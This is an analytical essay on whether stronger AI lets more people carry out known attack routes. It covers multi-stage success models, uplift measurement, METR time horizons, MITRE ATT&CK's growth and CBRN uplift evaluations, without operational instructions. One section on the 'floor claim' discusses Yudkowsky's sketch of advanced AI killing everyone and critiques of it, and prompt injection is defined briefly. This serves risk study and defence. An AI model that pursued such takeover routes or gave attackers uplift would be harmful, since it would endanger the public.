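# Whether more capable AI makes known but impractical attack routes feasible

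## The argument and a simple model of it

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Much of the worry about it concerns dangers that are decades older than AI systems. Historians have written about biological weapons programmes, security researchers publish accounts of how intruders got into computer networks, and the police explain how fraudsters operate. Most people who read such accounts could not act on them, because an attack takes training, money or months of effort, and usually fails.

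An attack route here means a general way of causing harm, described by its goal and stages but without instructions. A route is feasible for an actor who has the skill, time and money to carry it out and a non-negligible chance of success. A route that is feasible for a government laboratory may therefore be infeasible for one person. The question is whether more capable AI can make known routes feasible for people who could not use them before, even if nobody discovers anything new about the routes.

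### The premises

The argument that it can runs as follows.

1. An attack route is public, in the sense that anyone can learn its goal and its main stages.
2. Attacks by that route are rare because some of the stages are too hard for most of the people who would want to use it.
3. AI makes those stages easier for those people.
4. Enough of them would then try, and defences would not improve fast enough to cancel the gain.
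5. So the danger from the route grows, although the route itself has not changed.

The argument's premises are empirical, and the conclusion follows from them by little more than arithmetic. Short versions of the argument tend to omit the part about willing attackers and defences.

It is easy to check that a route is public but much harder to establish why attacks are rare, because there would be few successes whether almost nobody tried or many people tried and failed. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives its author's opinion that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If attacks were instead rare mostly because few people want to carry them out, making the stages easier would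 change little.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that disturbed individuals without skills might gain the most from AI, though he grants that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He makes this claim in a warning that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted. Who the barrier stops matters below, where the calculations include the number of weak actors.

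Whether AI makes a stage easier depends on why the stage is hard. Some stages require specific knowledge, meaning facts and procedures particular to one field, which a model may have stored or can look up. Others require general problem solving, which is the ability to plan, reason, diagnose failures and adapt across fields. A model that is good at general problem solving could help with a stage even if it has no specific knowledge of it, so withholding facts from the model would not be enough to prevent it from helping. Some stages also require tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually gained by practice. Researchers have begun to run laboratory trials to see how far a lack of tacit knowledge still limits people who have help from AI.

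"Easier" also needs a comparison. Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than the same kind of person does with other available resources. Those other resources are the baseline, usually internet access without AI. Whether a model provides uplift can depend on the baseline chosen. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices relative to the tools available in 2021, in a risk threshold that the research group SaferAI quotes in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A new model might show a lot of uplift by that standard even if it shows none over the model released six months earlier.

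*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a useful way to sort evidence on this point. Plausibility is whether an AI system can serve a given malicious purpose at all, performance is how well it does so, and observed use is whether anyone uses it that way in practice. A system that manages a task once, or comes close, shows plausibility. Feasibility also depends on reliability, cost and how far the system beats whatever the person would otherwise have used, all of which the framework counts as performance. Even when a system performs well, people may not try to use it this way. Records of observed use are direct evidence of whether they do, but they are subject to a selection effect because people hide this sort of behaviour.

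### Cheaper old attacks and new ones

The best-known early version of the argument is in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which separates the expansion of existing threats from the introduction of new ones. In the report, a threat is new if an AI system does something no human could do, or if an attacker exploits a flaw in somebody else's AI system. Existing threats expand partly because AI systems are often efficient, meaning that once trained they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and often scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies get the task done more times. AI systems also spread quickly, because software and research findings are easy to obtain.

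Brundage and colleagues argued that when efficient systems spread, more actors can carry out a given attack. If the systems are also scalable, actors who could already carry out the attack can do it more often. Targets that were not worth attacking before then become worth attacking. Their main example was the fraudulent e-mail written for one recipient, which works better than a mass mailing but takes skilled labour. An attacker who automates the research and writing uses the same deception but no longer has to choose between quality and quantity.

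They forecast this from general properties of AI and explained how it would happen, considering only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They also noted that other technologies make attacks easier. Cheap hobby drones, for example, had recently made aerial attacks possible for groups such as the Islamic State. A fair baseline has to include such changes, or we would wrongly attribute their effects to AI.

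Eight years later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, made a similar distinction for biology, between lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) deals with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with other software, when they operate specialised biological programs. Lowering barriers, the Forum writes, "does not necessarily require frontier AI systems to advance biological science itself". AI may only have to reduce the expertise people need to use what already exists, for instance by instructing them or by helping when something goes wrong. Raising the ceiling means that even sophisticated actors can do something they could not do before.

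The brief is dated 31 July 2026, rests largely on conversations with experts and has "preliminary" in its title. It shows that people inside the companies take the mechanism seriously, but experiments are needed to determine how large the effect is.

For keeping the possible effects apart, the best tool is a formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their risk models from four factors:

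expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

AI could increase the number of attempts, either by bringing in people who would not otherwise have tried the route or by letting the same people try it more often. It could also make each attempt more likely to succeed, or make the worst outcome worse. Discussions of AI risk often fail to separate these effects, but the evidence for each is different. For example, a trial that measures how well novices do with AI helps estimate the chance of success, but not how many novices want to do harm. The argument about unchanged routes needs only the number of attempts or their chance of success to rise. When the worst outcome gets worse, the route has often changed too, and then the distinction between known and novel threats matters.

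### Five stages

The third factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is where the multi-stage model comes in. Take an invented route with five stages. An attempt must pass all five, and the chance at each does not depend on what happened at the others. The chance of getting through is then the product of the five separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

P is 3.1% when every stage has a 50% chance of success and 32.8% when every stage has an 80% chance. Each stage's chance rises by a factor of 1.6, but P rises about tenfold because the gains multiply. A tester who looked at only one stage would have seen a moderate improvement and might have thought it unimportant. Murray and colleagues make the related point that an AI capability below the level of concern by itself may rise above it when combined with another.

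The result is different when one stage is much harder than the rest. Suppose four stages each have a 50% chance of success and the fifth has a 5% chance, so P is 0.31%. If AI raises the four easier stages to 95% but doesn't improve the fifth, P rises to 4.1%. P can't exceed 5%, however much AI improves those four stages.

This is true of any model in which several conditions must all hold, which *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, calls a conjunctive model. The probability that all the conditions hold cannot exceed the probability of any one of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several events is enough, so the overall probability is at least that of the likeliest event. A single attempt on a route is conjunctive, but a series of attempts is disjunctive if one success would be a disaster. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at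 least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰⁰. In the example with one hard stage, AI raises that chance from 27% to 98%.

| Chance at each stage | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five stages at 50% | 3.1% | 96% |
| Five stages at 80% | 32.8% | over 99.9% |
| Four at 50%, one at 5% | 0.31% | 27% |
| Four at 95%, one at 5% | 4.1% | 98% |
| Four at 100%, one at 5% | 5% | 99.4% |

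In this model, excellent AI makes an attacker 13 times as likely to succeed, but the attacker still fails at least 19 times in 20. A worried reader can correctly cite the first figure and a sceptic the second. How uplift is reported also matters, because the same change is both a thirteenfold increase and a rise of under four percentage points.

The hard stage in this example is a bottleneck, a stage whose difficulty limits the success of the whole route. Murray and colleagues describe earlier work on AI-aided cyberattacks that treated a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources, but they think the likelihood of success is the more universal measure. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks use normalised surprisal, which measures each stage's share of the total difficulty. It is the negative logarithm of the stage's chance of success, divided by the sum of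 the same quantity for all stages. In the invented route, the hard stage's share rises from 52% before AI to 94% afterwards because the other stages become easier, not because it becomes harder.

The stage that most limits an attack can also change as AI improves. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that in the one scenario SaferAI estimated with human experts, some stages remained obstacles at every level of AI capability, while others swapped ranks as the assumed AI improved. These are experts' judgements about what a model with a given test score would allow, and SaferAI has not yet checked them against real incidents. Still, they are a reason not to assume that today's hardest stage will remain the main obstacle.

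### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

So far every attempt has had the same chance of success, but real actors range from lone amateurs to states, and there are far more amateurs. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a risk-chain model to find out which end of this range poses the greater biological risk. In the model, an actor must pass N independent steps. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve in the actor's power, so weak actors nearly always fail, strong ones nearly always succeed, and the chance rises steeply in between. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones.

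In the model, if an attack did occur, a powerful actor would be the likely perpetrator, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps required falls, weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of success at each stage, one strong actor has a 90% chance, and everyone makes one attempt. With five stages, the expected number of successes is 0.32 for all the weak actors combined and 0.59 for the strong actor. With four stages, the figures are 1.6 and 0.66, and with three they are 8 and 0.73. Removing a stage multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by five but raises the strong actor's by only about 11%, so shorter chains mainly help weak actors.

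If AI makes every actor nearly certain to succeed at a stage, the result is almost the same as removing that stage. Even partial help can have a large effect. If AI doubles the weak actors' chance of success at each of the five stages from 20% to 40%, their expected successes rise from 0.32 to about 10. The strong actor has much less to gain on a known route, since even perfect help at every stage would only raise its expected successes from 0.59 to 1. For such an actor, the more important effect of AI may be what the Frontier Model Forum calls "raising the ceiling".

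Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors. This is the same effect as the 5% ceiling, and it weakens the alarming reading of their first result, because help with the easy steps does not bring in the many weaker actors if the hard step stays hard. They concluded that the steps towards an attack should be difficult and not easy to bypass. Their model uses assumed curves for actors' abilities, so finding out how strong and weak actors really compare would require data.

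### What the model leaves out

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Suppose half of all actors are capable and have an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3.1%. The true average success rate is 16.4%, because the capable actors, who are likely to pass each stage, account for nearly all the successes. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each figure is the success rate among actors who passed the earlier stages. An experimenter who tests each stage on a new group of average volunteers and multiplies the results can therefore greatly underestimate the danger. SaferAI lists independence among the simplifying assumptions of its cyber models.

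Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect. A 5% chance at the hard stage could mean that anyone who tries it has one chance in 20, or that one person in 20 can do it and the rest never will. If 100 unconnected people each make one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 98% on either reading. If one person makes 100 attempts, it is still 98% on the first reading but only about 5% on the second.

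The model also leaves out learning and assumes that a failure at any stage ends the attempt, but people often try again. If the hard stage allowed 20 independent tries at 5% each, the chance of passing it would be 64%, and with the other four stages at 95% the whole attempt would succeed 52% of the time. The 5% ceiling holds only where one failure is final. An AI model that can diagnose what went wrong might make each new try better informed or require fewer resources, which would weaken a bottleneck without supplying the missing skill outright.

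But trying again takes time and leaves traces. If every failed try carried a 10% chance of getting caught, the 64% would fall to 33%. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, accounts for this with separate terms for the share of capable people who would try in a given year and the share who would be caught or stopped. Righetti also notes that experts can reach vastly different conclusions with similar models, and cites two opposed analyses of nuclear terrorism. Using a model forces people to say where they disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right.

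The five-stage calculation holds defences constant while the attackers' AI improves. SaferAI acknowledges the same limitation in its cyber models. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that a system that examines software for flaws can be used for both attack and defence. Suppose defenders used AI to cut attackers' chance of success at the hard stage from 5% to 1%, while attackers kept their 95% chance at each of the other four. A single attempt would succeed 0.81% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 56%. That is well below the 98% calculated without better defences, but still twice the 27% at the start of the example.

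A deeper objection is that attackers adapt. A person who meets a blocked stage can wait, find a partner or pick another route. Engineers developed event trees, diagrams that give a probability to each branch in a sequence of events, for things like reactor accidents, in which nobody is looking for the system's weakest point. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a review of the US government's 2006 assessment, concluded that event trees alone are insufficient to model terrorism threats.

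The result also depends on the number of attempts, which the example arbitrarily sets at 100. If only five people ever tried, the chance of at least one success would rise from 1.6% to 19%, and if nobody tried, it would stay at zero whatever AI could do. The number of attempts can change too. A commenter on SaferAI's post objected that multiplying separate factors misses non-linear effects, in which the number of attacks rises sharply once an attack becomes attractive enough. Brundage and colleagues also expected some increase, in their case because AI can give attackers anonymity and distance from their victims, and so make them more willing to act. If difficulty has been deterring people, the few attempts on record understate how many would try once a route became easier, and there is no direct way to count those people from past attempts.

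## Whether human thinking time measures what an AI can devise

People who argue about what AI could do for an attacker often spend a few minutes trying to think of a workable way to cause a disaster themselves, then draw a conclusion about AI from the result. This exercise leads to at least three different claims, which people often confuse with one another.

- As a ceiling: if a person cannot think of a workable plan in a few minutes, an AI has none.
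- As a floor: whatever a person can think of quickly, a more capable system can at least match.
- As a measurement: AI systems complete tasks that take skilled people a certain amount of time.

The ceiling claim is about which plans exist, the floor claim is about a system that may not exist yet, and the measurement is about models that researchers have tested. Evidence for one is therefore mostly not evidence for the others.

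### The ceiling claim

The ceiling claim depends on inferring that no plan exists because a short search did not find one. A failed search is stronger evidence for this if it was likely to find any plan that existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable plan exists, and a 10% chance that a person would find it in five minutes if it did. After one failure, the probability that a plan exists falls only to 47%. If the person would have had a 90% chance of finding it, the probability falls to 9%. So the inference is reasonable for simple problems and weak for plans that draw on several fields or take weeks to work out. Asking more people helps less than one might expect, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

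The claim also treats a few minutes of human thought as a natural limit, but even a model that answers at once can now exceed it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. It roughly estimates that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Anything from 8 minutes to an hour remains possible, because the model solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such figures could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The set includes many puzzles, and the result should not be read as a measure of planning. But in ordinary use the same model can reason at length before it answers.

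### The floor claim

The best-known version of the floor claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he sketches one way this could happen and calls it "my lower-bound model". *Contra EY*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. Whatever the details of the scenario, the logic is that if a human can think of it, a much more capable system would have at least that option and might have better ones that no human has thought of.

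A scenario that people devise may be offered as a lower bound on what a more capable AI could devise. One objection is that no failed example could refute this claim. If a critic shows that the scenario would not work, a defender can answer that a cleverer system would have found something else, and can give the same answer to the next critic. The objection seems partly right, because a scenario supports a lower bound only if it would work.

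If a proposed route fails, it no longer shows the minimum an AI could devise, but its failure does not establish a maximum. The general claim that more capable AI makes impractical routes feasible would become less plausible only if greater intelligence gave no advantage on many proposed routes because materials or time were the limit.

For known attack routes, the floor can be based on one that people have already completed instead of an invented scenario. Such a route is known to work, so the dispute is about whether a particular actor with AI could repeat it.

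The floor claim also depends on what "more capable" means. If a system is at least as good as people at everything a plan requires, the claim is close to true by definition. Current models are far better than most people at some things and worse at others, so for them the claim has to be checked separately for each ability.

A different objection is that some things are unpredictable however intelligent the predictor is. Heninger and Johnson, in *The Power of Intelligence*, base this on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Their standard example is the weather, where detailed simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess from historical averages. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful forecast, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another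 ten. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate.

Several commenters replied that acting in the world is easier than predicting it. People cope with weather they can't forecast by preparing for whatever comes, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where it can still be controlled. A capable planner could likewise choose plans that don't depend on long forecasts. Another commenter qualified this by saying that steering a chaotic system requires continued contact with it.

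Kaj Sotala writes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that limits to prediction are real but do not imply that humans are anywhere near them. The chaos objection therefore works best against plans that need precise control of distant events. It has little force against a route that people have already completed, because they did so without superhuman forecasts.

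The objection from trial and error is stronger. *Contra EY* argues that an AI could not go straight from a design to a working technology, because inventions need many rounds of physical testing, which an AI would depend on humans to carry out. As evidence, the post notes that the Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, that mass production took another 23, and that the first mass-manufactured mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthesis.

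Yudkowsky anticipates part of this in his essay. He recalls that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and says this doubt has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Computation can evidently replace some experiments. The post's answer is that predicting a structure is still far from designing something complicated that works the first time.

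The post's own examples, however, weaken this objection for known routes. It lists projects that went quickly because they built on decades of earlier work, such as a jet aircraft that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days during the Second World War. When a technology already exists, other people have done much of the trial and error. But a newcomer can learn only part of what they know from written sources, and may have to repeat some of the trial and error to learn the rest. The objection is therefore strong when an AI has to invent a new weapon, but weaker when a person uses AI to follow a known route.

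### How METR measures a time horizon

The claim that human thinking time measures what an AI can devise has the most data behind it, nearly all from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. A model then attempts each task six times, with tools, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance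 of success from the task's length. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The gap between the two can be very large. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, and if the same curve held for shorter tasks, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on a few broken ones. Still, the calculation shows that a "five-hour horizon"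 is weak evidence of reliability, which matters for a route on which every stage has to succeed.

Horizons have grown fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admits that this forecast already looked much too conservative by early March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

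Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new task set includes much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish ones that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

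METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few of these tasks, so they give little basis for predicting how fast judgment will improve.

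### How far to trust the figures

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Even the doubling time could be wrong if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler did not test.

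Human time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

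A bigger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. According to Naam, the projections at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the real-world figures as an adjusted 16 minutes and about nine minutes. Naam's comparison is partly with extrapolations that other people built on METR's data, so it does not directly test METR's measurements. It is a good reason not to assume that a week-long horizon on software tasks carries over to a week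 of somebody's job, let alone to a week of work in another field.

### Many attempts and many agents

A horizon in hours measures the difficulty of one task. Readers often take it as a limit on what an AI can accomplish, but a user can run the model many times.

METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems could be shared out among 1,000 people or 1,000 copies of a model. A model with a one-hour horizon could therefore get through a search that would take one person months, provided the search splits into independent pieces. A longer horizon lets a model also do work that doesn't split, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

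Repeated attempts can also succeed at tasks longer than the 50% horizon. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, a task ten times as long as that horizon would have a 21% chance of success, and eight independent attempts would include at least one success 84% of the time. This is useful only to someone who can tell which attempts succeeded, because probably one or two of the eight answers would be right.

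Attempts on the same task are also not independent. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could raise its success rate on such tasks from about half to about two thirds, but the remaining third would need a different approach or a better model.

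### A result that no human time can measure

The time horizon is undefined for a task that no person has completed. In 2026 an AI system helped complete such a task in mathematics, involving the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so the first never sends two different points to the same place.

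In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The map fits on three lines. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

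Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, called the check "an extremely quick verification", but he considered it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish for a polynomial of this size, while a generic polynomial of the same degree has only 120 numbers to adjust. Mathematicians have since explained the map geometrically. A typical cubic polynomial splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three different ways, which is why the map can send three points to the same point.

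The counterexample refutes the ceiling claim as a general rule, because experts had looked for far longer than a few minutes and a short answer existed all along. It is much weaker evidence that AI can devise whatever it is asked for. A mathematician prompted the model in this case, and we seldom hear about the conjectures on which models make no progress. METR, by contrast, published the result of its request for new AI evaluations even though its staff could use none of the designs.

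### Whether cheap checking explains the contrast

In the same year, one model found a map that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, but others couldn't design an evaluation that METR would use. The effort needed to check an answer plausibly explains the difference.

Easy checking helps at two points. During training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a program can grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Later, when someone uses the model, an easy check lets it discard wrong answers and try again. A proof-checking program could confirm the Jacobian map, but METR needed its own staff to decide whether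 a proposed evaluation was useful.

People show a similar pattern. In a review of research on expertise, Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters and chess masters, who get quick and clear feedback, develop expertise, while stock brokers and clinical psychologists, who often lack such feedback, perform worse. If feedback also builds skill in people, the models' weakness at judgment is less specific to machines than it looks.

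But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. By Tao's count, nobody could have found the Jacobian map just by generating candidates and testing them, so something had to guide the search. The conjecture is also still open in two dimensions, where a counterexample, if one exists, would be just as easy to verify. Mathematicians had already posed the Jacobian conjecture as a precise question, while the models in METR's test had to work out for themselves what was worth measuring. Separating the effect of easy checking from that of other differences between the tasks would take an experiment that kept the problem the same and varied only how hard answers were to check.

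If checking matters as much as it seems to, the answer will differ between stages of an attack route. In software, an attacker can often find out in seconds whether something worked. Where a stage involves physical work or other people, a test may take weeks, cost money and attract attention, and the cause of a failure may be unclear. METR's judgment tasks are probably a better guide to such stages than the Jacobian counterexample. However, they involve no physical work, and the evaluation task requires something new, which a person following a known route may not need.

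## Whether the list of known attack routes is fixed

If the list of known attack routes is fixed, defenders can guard against each one and track how feasible it becomes as AI improves. But if new routes emerge, tests based on the current list will miss them.

Tests of AI models rely on such lists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out criteria for testing whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One criterion is that the attack scenarios cover the relevant range of threats. But testers can only write scenarios for threats somebody has thought of, so even a careful test gives no evidence about the others.

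### Three kinds of novelty

An attack route is new if nobody has publicly described its method before. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. This route was new in this sense because it could not exist before there were systems that follow written instructions.

A new variant keeps the goal and main stages of an old route but changes how the attacker carries out one stage. For example, an intruder might steal files from a company's rented cloud storage instead of from the company's own computers.

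A newly practical attack route is an old one that more people now have the skill, time and money to use. WaterISAC, the body through which water utilities share security warnings, describes an example in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. An intruder with no demonstrated expertise in industrial control systems was trying to reach them within hours of entering a utility's office network.

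Depending on how much detail a description includes, every attack could count as a new kind or none could. A practical test is whether existing defences would still work. By that test, a known route that has just become feasible is the easiest kind to deal with, since defenders already know what it looks like. However, they may have left it unguarded because so few people could use it.

### Eleven years of a public catalogue

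MITRE ATT&CK, a free catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks, is the best public record of how a list of known attack routes changes. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, sorts this behaviour into tactics (an attacker's short-term goals) and techniques (the means of achieving them). Since 2020 it has also listed sub-techniques, which are more specific means.

The first public version of the ATT&CK catalogue, from May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The latest version, from October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Techniques and sub-techniques total 706, more than seven times the original 96.

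| Version | Techniques | Sub-techniques | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2015 | 96 | none | First public version, for Windows only |
| July 2017 | 169 | none | MITRE added Mac and Linux |
| April 2018 | 219 | none | Security community contributed more entries |
| Just before July 2020 | 266 | none | MITRE had added cloud services |
| July 2020 | 156 | 272 | MITRE re-sorted the whole list |
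| April 2026 | 222 | 475 | MITRE split one tactic in two |
| October 2026 | 227 | 479 | MITRE added AI-enabled techniques |

Much of this growth is not evidence of new attacks. The clearest case is July 2020, when the number of entries rose by 61%, from 266 to 428, because MITRE reorganised the list. MITRE (2020) briefly explains each of the well over a hundred "new" entries for company networks. Most combine similar behaviours, split one out of an existing entry, or move an old technique within the list. Only one has the note "New technique based on contribution".

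Wider scope explains another part of the catalogue's growth. MITRE's *Updates* (2017) counts 169 techniques across three operating systems, 140 of them for Windows. So 29 of the 73 techniques added since 2015 were there only because the catalogue now covered Mac and Linux. The other 44 applied to Windows, which it had covered from the start, and they could be inventions or old behaviour that MITRE had only just recorded. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) reports that in 2019 the organisation added or updated 36 techniques for cloud services, which companies had been renting for over a decade.

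Public records also lag behind what attackers do. Strom and colleagues explain that victims and investigators never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. Until 2019, ATT&CK had no tactic for destroying or disrupting systems because it had focused on information theft. MITRE added one after a rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks, some of which had happened years earlier.

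The tactics have changed much less than the techniques. Strom and colleagues expected this because they thought attackers' goals were unlikely to change. MITRE's *Updates* (2024) records 14 tactics in April 2024, and the number rose to 15 two years later when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two.

The count can also miss real novelty, because MITRE normally edits an existing entry when it learns of a behaviour that isn't conceptually different from a listed one in how attackers carry it out or how defenders stop it. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, a very common way of attacking websites through their databases, which has no entry of its own because MITRE treats it as a variation on exploiting public-facing software.

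More importantly, ATT&CK lists the steps of attacks, not whole routes, so a new route made entirely of old steps would not change the count. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found a similar problem in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* when they sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, but ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that chained the steps together by itself.

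MITRE deliberately leaves out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or not useful enough. If AI made one of those practical, it would appear in the catalogue as a new entry, even if researchers had described it years earlier, but no entry would be added for a technique that was already listed. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how far AI is making known routes practical.

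Some of the growth must still be genuine, because attackers can't have used AI-enabled techniques before there was AI capable of them. Between April and October 2026, the list for company networks grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques, net of removals, which is slow growth for a period of rapid progress in AI. But MITRE needs evidence before it adds an entry, and evidence of AI-enabled techniques is hard to get. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) says that much of attackers' use of public AI services happens where the target organisation can't see it.

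### Foreseeing a danger before it is public

ATT&CK mostly records what attackers have already done. It is much harder to test whether an AI model could help someone foresee a danger that isn't on any list. The model's training data may already describe a public danger, and publishing a test based on a secret one could reveal it.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a small experiment that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran just before the publication of a report on mirror bacteria in December 2024. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The 299-page report, which Esvelt wrote with a group of other scientists, warned that these organisms could be catastrophic.

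Twelve people with graduate training in biology who didn't know about the report had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such a bacterium. Esvelt randomly assigned ten to use web search and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The other two had only web search. AI models then graded the answers against criteria taken from the report.

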